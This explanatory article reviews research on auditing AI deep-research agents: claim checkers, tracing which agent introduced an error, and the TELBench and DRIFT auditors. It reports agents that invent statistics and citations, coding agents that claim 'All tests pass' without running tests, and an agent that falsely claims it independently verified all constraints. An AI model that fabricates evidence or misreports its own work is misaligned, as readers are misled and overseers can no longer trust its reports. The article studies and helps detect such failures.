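The first four are too close to rank confidently. The combined rates also mix fabrications with misattributions, and the mix differs between agents. OpenAI's agent and Grok each fabricated roughly 15% of their claims, which leaves about 7% misattributed for OpenAI's agent and 12% for Grok. Salesforce's agent, the only open-source system of the six, misattributed more than 20% of its claims and fabricated at most about 12%. A check that ignored citations, like the one Yen and colleagues used, would have counted only the fabrications, and Salesforce's agent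 would no longer have had the worst result.

These figures don't estimate how often the products make mistakes in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues selected the 100 questions to provoke errors. For the February version, they ran Gemini's agent on questions from three existing collections and kept the 75 on which it made the most errors, counting all kinds. Gemini still had the lowest rate in the table, although this selection could have counted against it. For the current version, they selected the questions using two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, and they note that other agents might have led to a somewhat different set.

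The other 25 questions have no answer. Zhan and colleagues took solvable questions, changed one detail in each, and spent about 30 minutes per question confirming that no answer fit. One original question was about a town with a carving of the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday. In the altered version, the ship sank on Halloween. An agent that doesn't notice that a question has no answer may well make one up.

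The benchmark contains 50 questions with short answers and 50 requests for long reports. The short-answer questions produced more fabrication, and the report requests produced more misattribution, probably because long reports contain more citations that could be wrong.

The rates also cover different parts of the runs. For most systems they include the agent's notes as well as its report, but Grok's interface exposed only the final report and the addresses of the retrieved pages. Grok's 27.4% therefore covers only its reports, and could be higher or lower if its notes were included.

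Missing records are a more serious problem for the five commercial products, whose logs Zhan and colleagues reconstructed from web interfaces. If an agent read a page that the interface didn't display, a claim taken from that page has no support in the reconstructed log, so the checker will label it a fabrication even if the agent copied it word for word. Salesforce's agent is open source, so its log didn't depend on what a company chose to display. Its errors were mostly misattributions, which is weak evidence that gaps in the other logs turned some misattributions into apparent fabrications, since the agents also differ in many other ways.

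### How accurate the checker is

The complete procedure for finding passages and testing claims was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER and 87.3% of the time on SciFact-Open. Both collections distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that lack enough evidence, but Zhan and colleagues merged the two into "unsupported" because their checker doesn't separate them.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to research reports. Zhan and colleagues chose the passage length and similarity threshold on FEVER, and their classifier's name indicates that it was also trained on FEVER. SciFact-Open's technical claims are also closer to those in research reports. But the claims in both collections already make sense on their own, whereas a report checker has to extract its claims first and may distort them.

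Neither test covers the distinction between misattribution and fabrication, because the claims have no citations that could be wrong. A misattribution can be labeled a fabrication if the supporting passage on an uncited page isn't among the five that the checker selects. The opposite mistake can happen if the judge accepts a passage that is only vaguely related to the claim. This second mistake has more chances to occur in a run with hundreds of documents, since the checker selects the five most similar passages from a much larger pool.

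The other main validation was the audit of 20 runs described earlier, none of them on the benchmark's own questions. The two annotators worked independently, and their agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They then resolved every disagreement through discussion, and Zhan and colleagues used the resulting labels to improve the checker's prompts. Over three rounds of this procedure, the share of reviewed units in which the annotators found discrepancies fell from 71% to about 46% and then to about 4%.

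The fall from 71% to 4% shows that the prompts improved, but the final figure is probably too low. The description suggests that the same 20 runs were used in every round, in which case the prompts were tested on the runs they had been adjusted to fit. A fresh set of runs would have given a better estimate.

The paper's summary of the outcome is also hard to reconcile with its numbers. It grades the final checker "clean", which it defines as no critical error and at most five minor discrepancies in a run. But a run averages about 441 claims and actions, and 4% of that is nearly 18.

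The audit's annotators checked whether the software had reconstructed the logs faithfully, split the text correctly, assessed the agent's actions properly and traced errors back to earlier errors. The listed checks don't include whether a passage supported a claim; Zhan and colleagues relied on FEVER and SciFact-Open for that.

Human labels for support would have been useful but not conclusive. *DeepFact* reports that experts are much more reliable when they review disputed verdicts with evidence in front of them than when they label claims once. In its procedure, a program that disagrees with an existing label must submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. After four rounds, experts' accuracy on a set of claims with known answers reached 90.9%. According to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond fabrication*, nobody studying agent-written papers had compared such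 verdicts with blinded human labels claim by claim, or repeated them with a second, independently configured judge.

### When most flags are wrong

Even at 87.3% accuracy, most of a checker's flags can be wrong if few claims are unsupported. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the checker is right 87.3% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It will correctly flag about 9 of the 10 unsupported claims. It will also flag 12.7% of the 90 supported claims, or about 11, so about 11 of its 20 flags will be wrong.

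A careful agent gets a higher proportion of false alarms than a careless one, even if the checker works equally well on both, because the careful agent's report has fewer unsupported claims. If 30 of the 100 claims are unsupported, about 26 flags are right and 9 are wrong. If the checker instead has FEVER's 95.2% accuracy and 10 claims are unsupported, about 10 flags are right and 4 are wrong.

This also affects the rates in the table of six systems. If the checker were 87.3% accurate on both supported and unsupported claims, it would flag 22% of claims when only about 12% were unsupported. If it were 95.2% accurate on both, it would flag 22% when about 19% were unsupported. These corrections are rough because nobody has measured the checker's error rates on these runs, but the gap between 12% and 19% is larger than most of the differences between the systems.

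The two error rates probably aren't equal. The judge accepts claims when in doubt, so it should raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. If it accepted 95% of supported claims and caught 75% of unsupported ones, the first example would have 7 or 8 correct flags and 4 or 5 wrong ones, and the judge would miss 2 or 3 unsupported claims.

For claims in the final report, the second round can't remove a false alarm. Suppose the operator's page supports a claim, but the judge misses this in the first round. The claim then becomes a misattribution if the wider search finds support and a fabrication if it doesn't, and the grounding score counts it either way. A reviewer should therefore reread the cited page before changing a link that the checker has rejected.

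### Evidence the agent ignored

A report can pass every claim check and still mislead its reader. Suppose the Harwick agent had also retrieved the magazine's later correction, which gave the output as 142 gigawatt-hours, but left it out of the report. The checker would still accept the figure of 412, because it requires only one supporting document and the original article is enough.

To detect omissions of this kind, Zhan and colleagues group the retrieved passages into clusters with similar content and rank the clusters by relevance to the parts of the user's question. A cluster counts as used if any of its passages supported one of the agent's claims. Each unused cluster *c* gets a penalty:

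$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

Here $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank (1 for the most relevant), and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. The penalty is therefore largest when an agent ignores a large, highly relevant cluster and uses less relevant ones. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum, so it runs from about 0 to 1.

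Suppose there are four clusters, with 3, 2, 2 and 1 passages in order of relevance, and the agent uses only the second and third. The first cluster gets a penalty of 3 × 2 / 1 = 6. The fourth gets 0, because no cluster ranks below it. With two unused clusters, the total penalty would be highest if the agent ignored the first two, at 6 + 2 = 8. The score is 6 / 8, or 0.75.

In the February 2026 results, Salesforce's agent had the lowest score, 0.10, and Grok the highest, 0.48. The low score doesn't necessarily mean Salesforce's agent is better. It also retrieved less relevant material, and Zhan and colleagues think it may have gathered a narrower, safer set of documents, which would have left it less to ignore.

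Yen and colleagues used a simpler measure that has the same drawback. Because BrowseComp has known answers, their judge could search the tool responses for runs in which the agent had found the correct answer but not used it. This happened in 30.7% of SLIM's runs and 26.0% of Search-o1's, compared with 0.7% of ReAct's and 1.7% of those by Hugging Face's system. SLIM and Search-o1 were also the two most accurate systems. They searched longer and found the answer more often, so they had more chances to overlook it.

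The cluster score doesn't require a known answer, so it also works for open-ended reports. But it can't distinguish an oversight from a sensible omission, so an agent that discards a relevant but outdated page gets the same penalty as one that overlooks a correction. A whole cluster also counts as used if one passage in it supported a claim. If the original article and the correction were in the same cluster, which is likely since they concern the same figure, the agent would get no penalty for ignoring the correction.

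Agents seem especially likely to overlook small clusters. Zhan and colleagues found that, among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, all six systems ignored small ones more often than large ones. The pattern remained when they compared clusters of nearly equal relevance. A fact found on ten websites is therefore more likely to reach the report than an equally relevant fact found on only one.

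## Finding which step introduced an error: local tests in three open-source systems

A fabrication label means that nothing in the log supports a claim. To repair the agent, a developer also needs to know which step introduced the claim, because the search tool, a researcher's note and the final write-up would each need a different repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems to support work on identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed task. Hirsch and colleagues try to identify the agent and step responsible for an error in a single sentence of a research report by checking each agent's output against the text that agent received. They applied this method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

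### How the three systems divide the work

AI-Q's orchestrator first passes the user's question to a planner. According to NVIDIA's documentation for this part of AI-Q, *Deep Researcher Agent*, the planner runs some searches and returns an outline with four to six queries matched to its sections. A researcher runs the queries and writes notes. The orchestrator drafts the report from the notes, checks it for gaps and calls the researcher again, for up to two rounds by default. At the end, a program deletes any citation that doesn't match a source retrieved during the run. In the study, the orchestrator and planner ran on GPT-5.2 and the researcher on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small open model. Tavily, a commercial search service, supplied the page excerpts and the composed answers described earlier.

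MS-Agent's orchestrator writes its plan before any search runs. A small model, GPT-5 nano, summarizes each page found and picks out key excerpts, but pages under 2,000 characters go through whole. A researcher running on GPT-5 mini turns this material into "evidence notes", each with its own identifier and a list of source URLs. A reporter, also on GPT-5 mini, drafts the chapters and cites the notes by identifier. The orchestrator, on GPT-5, edits the draft and is supposed to replace the identifiers with URLs that a reader can open. The project page for ModelScope's *MS-Agent* presents this indexed store of evidence as a way to make reports more trustworthy and easier to trace.

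*TrajectoryKit* (Lugoloobi, 2026) describes a framework that runs on the user's own hardware and records every turn and tool call. In the study, all its agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The orchestrator assigns the research tasks and replaces the whole draft with each revision.

At least two of the systems earned their leaderboard positions with other models. ModelScope reports that its second-place entry used Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.2, and NVIDIA describes AI-Q's deep researcher as built on fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super models. The study's results therefore apply to the configurations it tested, and the ranked versions might make different mistakes.

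### Testing an agent against its own inputs

Checkers usually measure citation recall on the finished report. This is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. If a sentence fails, the score doesn't show which agent was at fault. Hirsch and colleagues therefore add a local test, which judges each agent as if its inputs were correct and properly cited. Everything an agent writes must follow from what it received, and the agent must carry over the citations for the material it used. It should leave uncited material alone.

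An orchestrator that copies a false figure from a researcher's note, along with the note's citation, passes this test. The researcher should fail when the checker compares that note with the pages the researcher read. Each comparison is also easier than checking the whole run, because the judge reads only what one agent received, which might be a few notes instead of hundreds of full documents. But a sentence that passes a local test may still be wrong, and its cited page may not support it.

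### The five steps and the four errors

GPT-5 mini is the judge at every step. The checker processes one sentence at a time and skips any that the judge classifies as needing no citation.

In step 1, the judge reads everything the agent received and copies out the passages that support the sentence. A program searches for each passage in the text it supposedly came from and rejects it if the wording differs even slightly, so the judge can't make up evidence. In a separate request, the judge assesses whether the passages together support the sentence. If either check fails, the judge gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to five times. If it still fails, the checker records a failed evaluation and drops the sentence from the results.

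If the inputs don't fully support the sentence, the error is a **hallucination** and the test ends. The AI-Q sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety, described earlier, got this label for its two unsupported parts. This should concern a developer even though the cited page discusses some of the same points, because the orchestrator added material that its researchers hadn't given it, and next time the cited page may not support what it adds.

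A hallucination in this sense isn't necessarily a fabrication as Zhan and colleagues define it. If the researcher had fetched the page but left a point out of its note, a sentence making that point would fail the local test, even though a search of the whole log would find support for it.

The paper treats partial support inconsistently. Its main text counts a partly supported sentence as a hallucination, as in the Japanese example. Its pseudo-code assigns that label only if the judge finds no supporting passages, and discards a partly supported sentence when the retries run out. If the software followed the pseudo-code, the study would undercount hallucinations.

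Steps 2 and 3 test whether a sentence depends on uncited passages. The judge identifies the citations that belong to each supporting passage, including citations elsewhere in the same note. The checker then removes the passages with no citation, and the judge decides whether the rest still support the sentence. If they don't, the error is **uncited input reliance**. For example, one AI-Q report said that inspecting a model's attention (a measure of which inputs the model gives most weight) can show which time steps or features influenced it. The sentence cited a journal article, but the information came from a researcher's synthesis that gave no source for it.

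In step 4, the judge identifies the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**. For example, a researcher wrote in a note that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of their price relative to intrinsic value, and linked to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator paraphrased the statement and dropped the link.

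If the sentence does have citations, step 5 compares them with those of the supporting passages. The checker keeps the passages

$$S_{\text{aligned}} = \{\sigma \in S_{\text{cited}} : C_\sigma \subseteq C_s\}$$

where $S_{\text{cited}}$ is the set of cited supporting passages, $C_\sigma$ is the set of citations for passage $\sigma$, and $C_s$ is the set of citations for the sentence. If these passages no longer support the sentence, the error is **insufficient citations**. In one case, a report gave the average duration of different parts of central banks' reserves, such as 10 months for the part held for liquidity. It cited one World Bank document, while the researcher's note had taken the figures from another.

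This rule is strict if a passage has several citations. Suppose a note gives the Harwick barrage's capacity as 90 megawatts and cites both the operator and the trade magazine. An orchestrator that repeats the figure and cites only the operator will fail, even if the operator's page gives the capacity, because its sentence omits the note's citation to the magazine. It would pass if the judge had also found, in step 1, a second passage citing only the operator. According to the main text, the judge should list every supporting passage, even redundant ones, which would help it find such a passage, but in the prompt, the instruction is to list only a minimal set from each document.

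### How reliable the verdicts are

Hirsch and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human labels for 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students from a pool of four labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The possible labels were the four errors, "no issues" and "doesn't need citations". Before arbitration, the students' Cohen's kappa was 0.71. The program matched the final human label for 38 of the 50 sentences (76%), with a kappa of 0.62.

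With so few sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The 76% figure also counts confusing two kinds of citation error the same as missing a hallucination, so the program may be better at telling correct sentences from faulty ones than the figure suggests. The students saw the plans, notes and source lists that AI-Q's orchestrator works from, so the comparison covers only report sentences. It doesn't show how well the program judges researchers' notes, search answers or anything from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit.

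The students also marked the input passages they had relied on, and the program selected the same supporting sentences in 75% of the relevant cases.

Some of the mistakes probably come from the prompts. Steps 2 and 4 use a version of DEER's six claim types, which GPT-5 mini often got wrong in DEER's own test. If the judge misses a citation at the end of a paragraph, it labels a properly cited sentence an uncited output. Missing a supporting passage's citation can also lead it to wrongly report uncited input reliance.

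The prompts for step 1 also apply different standards. The judge has to find support for every factual claim when it extracts passages, but the second check uses the lenient prompt, which accepts a sentence as fully supported if most of its information is supported. A sentence with four facts, one of them invented, could fail the first standard and meet the second. The retry message then requires the judge to make the two verdicts agree, and one option is to upgrade partial support to full support. A judge that had correctly detected the invented fact might therefore end up marking the sentence as fully supported.

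Discarding failed evaluations can also distort the error rates. The judge is most likely to run out of retries on sentences whose support is partial or scattered, and these are probably wrong more often than average. The study excludes tables too, although a report comparing products or countries may put most of its numbers in them.

The method also depends on the adapters, the programs that determine what each agent received. AI-Q's orchestrator gets a researcher's findings both as a final message and by opening files the researcher wrote. The adapter covers both routes and attributes each file to the agent that last wrote to it. If it missed the files, the method would label every claim taken from them as a hallucination. Anyone applying the method to a fourth system would have to write a new adapter and check it for missed routes.

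### From the report back to the retrieved pages

The checker first measures citation recall to trace errors in a finished report. It takes the cited pages from the log and ignores any cited address that the system never retrieved.

The checker then applies the local test to each sentence that failed, starting with the agent that produced the final report. If the test finds an error, the checker attributes the error to that agent and stops. Otherwise, the test has found supporting passages with matching citations, and the checker looks up which agent wrote each passage and tests that agent in the same way. If the checker reaches a retrieved page without finding an error, it stops without attributing an error to any agent, even though the sentence failed the original check.

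One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to integrate tracking data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases, and it cited real articles. The orchestrator passed its local test because a researcher's note contained the same plan and citations. The researcher also passed, because it had taken the plan from an answer composed by Tavily. That answer failed because none of its source pages mentioned the plan.

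In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for resizing a Google computing cluster on a schedule, including command-line options that don't appear in the cited documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to general advice about schedules. That advice followed from the researcher's note, so the checker had to test the researcher to find the invention. A third report gave the share of assets that large pension investors hold in infrastructure. The researcher had found the figures in other documents but cited only an OECD survey that didn't support them, and the orchestrator copied the figures and the citation.

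The checker works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it meets, so it finds the last error made and can miss earlier ones. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the checker reports uncited output at the orchestrator and never tests the researcher's note. A false alarm at the orchestrator also ends the search. The method therefore tends to attribute too many errors to the orchestrator and too few to earlier agents. For citation errors, the checker could reduce this bias by continuing to trace the supporting passages after it attributes an error.

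### How often each agent makes mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench. For each question, they sampled up to ten sentences per agent, including sentences that did not reach the final report.

Excerpts got a simpler test, in which the judge assessed whether the source page supported the whole excerpt, because cutting a passage out of a page can change its meaning. An appendix instead describes a test for an exact match with the page, which wouldn't detect changes in meaning. Under either test, copied text is much easier to get right than a newly written sentence.

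| System | Agent | Model | Outputs with a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | Search excerpts | Tavily service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Search answers | Tavily service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Page excerpts | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Page summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
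| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Page digests | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The planner's figure leaves out missing citations, because AI-Q's plans don't have citations by design.

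Agents that handled one page at a time did best. MS-Agent's page summaries contained one mistake in 110 sampled outputs, while Tavily's answers, which combine up to three pages, were wrong in 62.0% of cases. The models may explain part of the difference, since Tavily's is unknown. But MS-Agent's summaries come from the smallest model in that system, and the larger GPT-5 mini made far more mistakes when combining sources. Summarizing one page is easier, and citation errors are unlikely because there is only one possible source. The model still matters, since TrajectoryKit's digests also cover one page each but had a mistake rate of 14.9%.

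The agents also differed in how many of their mistakes were hallucinations. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes but 31% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes, 78% of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that agents later in the process hallucinate less, and suggest that this is because they use stronger models.

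These are shares of mistakes, though, so an agent that makes many mistakes can have a low share and still hallucinate often. Multiplying each share by the agent's mistake rate gives the proportion of all sampled sentences that were hallucinations. In AI-Q, this falls from about 56% for the researcher to 10% for the orchestrator, which has a stronger model but also an easier task, since it edits an existing draft. In MS-Agent, where the researcher and reporter use the same model, it doesn't improve, at about 43% for the researcher and 48% for the reporter.

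TrajectoryKit fits the explanation based on model strength, because it uses one small model throughout and, at every stage, most of its mistakes are hallucinations. But the systems differ in too many ways to settle the question. Hirsch and colleagues say settling it would require running one system with the same model in every role.

### Where the errors in the final reports came from

| System | Citation recall | Agents blamed for errors | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
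| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, search answers 0.4% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

For AI-Q, the checker attributed 200 errors to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often in the sampled sentences. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report because the orchestrator left that material out or restated it without the faulty detail. Others may have reached the report but not been counted, because the checker had already stopped at the orchestrator. The published figures don't show how many mistakes fall into each group, so they can't establish that 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator.

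About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations, and uncited output alone accounted for 48%. These errors may be easier to fix than hallucinations because the researcher's note already contains the missing citation. Mistakes in step 4, where the judge decides which citations belong to a sentence, would affect the 48% figure most.

MS-Agent's recall was low partly because its orchestrator sometimes left the identifiers of evidence notes in the final report instead of replacing them with addresses. An identifier such as "02e74b" is useless to a reader, so the checker ignored it, and the sentence failed if it had no other supporting citation. A program that looked up each note and inserted its listed addresses could repair many of these sentences without changing their wording. Almost all of the orchestrator's errors (99%) involved citations.

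TrajectoryKit's reports had a more serious problem. Hirsch and colleagues read some of them and found that the orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Only 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's sentences that needed a citation had adequate support. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so someone choosing between the two systems by that score wouldn't learn of the problem.

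Stopping early also affected the blame figures for TrajectoryKit. Its researchers made mistakes in half of their sampled sentences, but the checker never assigned an error to a researcher because the orchestrator's sentences failed so often.

TrajectoryKit's researchers don't attach citations to individual sentences, so the adapter credits each sentence with every address found by the researcher that wrote it. Hirsch and colleagues call this the conservative choice because it favours finding support. But it could have the opposite effect under the rule in step 5, because an orchestrator that cited only the right page would fail for omitting the others. This can't explain much of TrajectoryKit's result, since only 4% of its orchestrator's errors involved citations.

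### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then used these findings to choose two changes to AI-Q, which they tested separately. The first change removed the researcher's notes from the orchestrator's inputs and kept only the raw excerpts from the pages the notes cited. The researcher had been AI-Q's least reliable agent, and the excerpts had been its most reliable material. The second change added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations.

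They ran all three versions on the 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much an average might vary by chance.

| Version | Quality (RACE) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original AI-Q | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction about citations | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

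The evidence for an increase in recall is weak, although Hirsch and colleagues call the increase substantial. Recall rose by 5.2 points with the excerpts and 5.1 with the instruction. If the versions' scores were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 5.7 and 5.0 points. Each gain is therefore roughly one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The evidence for the 6.5-point increase in precision with the excerpts is stronger, at 1.8 standard errors, but still below the usual threshold of about 2.

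The scores probably aren't independent, because all the versions answered the same questions. If some questions are hard for every version to cite well, comparing the versions question by question would remove much of this variation. But for the gain from the excerpts to reach two standard errors, the two versions' scores across questions would need a correlation of about 0.8. The paper gives only each version's average, so readers can't check the correlation. More runs per question would also help, since an agent's reports can vary between runs.

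The 50 questions include the 20 that Hirsch and colleagues used to diagnose the errors. Both changes are general enough that they probably don't depend on particular questions, but results for the other 30 alone would have been a cleaner test.

The types of error after the second change are better evidence that the instruction had an effect. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, much too large a drop to be due to a few lucky sentences. But citation-related errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds, uncited input reliance and insufficient citations, must have grown from about 22% to 47% combined. The orchestrator seems to have started citing sentences it would previously have left uncited, but often without all the sources they needed.

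The share of errors attributed to the researcher rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, but the researcher didn't necessarily get worse. Its share would rise if the orchestrator made fewer errors. The checker may also have caught researcher errors that it previously missed, because it checks a researcher's note only when the orchestrator's sentence passes.

NVIDIA has since changed the part of its *Deep Researcher Agent* that these findings concern. In a later version, a separate writer agent composes the report from the plan, the notes and the list of captured sources, while the orchestrator mainly coordinates the other agents. A developer using that version would have to give the citation instruction to the writer agent, and would need a new adapter to test whether it helps.

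## Checking what the agent says about its own research: TELBench and DRIFT

Some sentences in a report describe the research itself, such as "all constraints were independently verified" or "no source was found", and no web page can confirm them. Suppose the agent writes in the tidal power report that it checked Harwick's output against the meter readings. The operator's page would look the same whether or not it did. A reader can find out from the log, which shows whether the agent ever opened a page with meter readings.

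The checkers described so far mostly ignore sentences about the agent's own research or test them loosely. DEER doesn't verify descriptions of the report, and Zhan and colleagues' judge accepts text from a page as proof of an action involving that page. The text shows that the agent opened the page, but not that it compared anything with it.

Logs of coding agents show that their reports can claim more than their work supports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" although its log contained only file reads and text searches, with no test runs. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent did run a check, but it reported "All clean" based on an output line that recorded only that the run had finished. A checker that looked only for a matching action would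 catch the first claim but miss the second.

A claim that something doesn't exist should be read as a claim that the agent didn't find it. The log can show that the agent searched for Harwick's 2021 output and that none of the pages it opened gave a figure. But a page with the figure may still exist, and the search tool may have limits that the agent doesn't mention and the log doesn't record.

### A correct answer with a false claim of verification

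*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to name an essay on a 19th-century conflict, written in 2008 by a PhD candidate in history. One clue was that the essay's author gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. Another concerned the education of an academic thanked in the acknowledgments. The answer was "Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors", which is about the Crimean War.

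The orchestrator started with the talks, the most distinctive clue, and sent a worker agent to find historians who matched. The worker reported a comprehensive search and named Alexis Peri as the author of seven such talks. But the log contains no tool calls by the worker, and several of the talks it listed weren't clearly about the siege. The orchestrator repeated the count and added that it had confirmed Peri's education, the essay, the acknowledgments and the education of another historian, Victoria Frede. The final report gave the correct title and claimed that all the constraints had been independently verified.

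A benchmark that compares only the title with the answer key would give this run full marks. Peri may even have given seven talks on the siege. But the agent falsely claims to have checked, which could persuade a reader not to check.

This verdict depends on the log being complete. Before treating the missing calls as evidence, a checker should confirm that the same software records workers' calls in other runs. The doubtful talk titles are a problem even if the log is incomplete.

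### How TELBench was built

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs to study this and other kinds of error. They gave each of 465 questions from the BrowseComp, GAIA and xbench benchmarks to three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent.

They then cut each log into spans, which are consecutive steps with one local objective, such as finding candidates or verifying a date. A new span begins when the agent changes its search target, candidate set, time period or the condition it is checking. Retries and reworded queries stay in the same span if they serve the same objective.

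Two language models from different companies proposed error spans for each run. Two human experts, from a pool of seven, then read the whole run and accepted, rejected or added labels. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this work. The experts marked a span as an error if it introduced, relied on or finalized a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected didn't count as errors.

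The experts found at least one error span in 1,890 runs (67.7%). Errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs with a wrong answer and 36.9% of those with a correct one. These percentages imply that about half the runs reached the correct answer, and that roughly 500 of those contained an error. The 36.9% includes errors of every type, so it doesn't measure how often agents falsely claim to have verified something.

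The agent rarely made errors while searching. The experts marked only 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote up the result. A checker that looked only for bad searches would therefore miss most of the errors.

The TELBench benchmark consists of 1,000 of the 1,890 runs with errors. Wang and colleagues classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. The hard runs tend to be longer, with subtler errors and more harmless exploration around them. Each run has about 12 spans on average. The tested model receives the question and the text of the spans in order, and has to list the spans that contain errors.

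### How DRIFT tracks claims

DRIFT, an auditing program from the same paper, looks for the point where an agent starts to treat a claim as settled. It has three main stages, with specialist checks before the last one, and all of them use a language model.

The first stage, the Claim Keeper, reads the whole run and writes a ledger of the claims that determined its course. Wang and colleagues define each entry as

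$$c_k = (a_k, i_k, b_k, U_k, \tau_k, \sigma_k)$$

An entry for the essay run might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Possible entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a_k$ | The claim | Peri gave seven talks on the siege in 2018 and 2019 |
| $i_k$ | Span that introduces it | 3 |
| $b_k$ | Span where later work first depends on it | 4 |
| $U_k$ | Spans that use it | 4, 5 |
| $\tau_k$ | Type of claim | Evidence |
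| $\sigma_k$ | Status | Finalized |

The status can also be exploratory, tentative or consequential. A name in a search query is exploratory, but becomes consequential if the agent treats it as the answer. The prompt specifies a compact ledger, preferably of three to five claims. That suits questions with short answers, but an auditor that kept only five claims from a long report could easily leave out a sentence about verification.

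Next, the Support Seeker looks for evidence in the run and gives each consequential claim one of four statuses:

- **Direct:** the run establishes the decisive point, for example with a page that lists all seven talks.
- **Weak:** there is related evidence, but the decisive point is only implied, partial or unchecked. A search snippet mentioning "several talks" would be weak support for seven.
- **Missing:** nothing in the run establishes the claim.
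- **Conflicting:** something in the run contradicts it, such as a CV that lists only five talks.

The spans contain the agent's own statements as well as tool output, and the prompt has no explicit instruction for the Support Seeker to discount those statements. It could therefore treat the agent's claim that it had verified the talks as evidence that it had. A safer design would show the Support Seeker the tool results separately.

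The Support Seeker deliberately sends the specialists more doubtful claims than will turn out to be errors. The six specialist checks cover entities, constraints, evidence, retrieval, computations and the agent's process. The entity check, for example, tests whether the agent has identified the right person. A specialist can label a claim as supported, contradicted, harmfully unsupported, or insufficiently supported but harmless. The last label covers cases such as when the agent later abandoned the claim or the log is merely incomplete.

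The last stage, the Dependency Tracer, selects the spans to mark. It starts with the suspicious spans from the earlier stages and removes any that contain only a search, a failed tool call or an abandoned candidate. It keeps spans where the agent commits to an unsupported claim or builds on one. If the agent gives up, the tracer marks the unsupported decision to stop rather than every failed search before it.

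One run shows why this distinction is hard to make. The agent had to identify a snooker match from facts about its players, breaks and referee. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship Final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, then looked up the match statistics and the referee. One condition concerned the year the loser turned professional, and the agent used Zhao's year to satisfy it, although Zhao had won.

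Most of the simpler auditors marked only this obvious contradiction. The experts had also marked the span where the agent first proposed the match, a later span where it called the match a strong candidate, and the final answer. DRIFT marked the same four spans when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek. But in the first span, the agent had already tried several other candidates and called this one *likely*, so another expert might reasonably have considered that span exploration.

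### Results by model and difficulty

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a single direct prompt that gives a model the whole run and asks for the error spans. They also compared it with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, adapted for the task. The table gives F1 for the selected spans, with the easy score before the slash and the hard score after it.

| Model | Direct prompt | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
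| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 / 17.3 | 13.0 / 10.6 | 22.5 / 16.6 | 57.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 / 30.7 | 36.0 / 32.2 | 40.0 / 34.1 | 58.5 / 43.5 |
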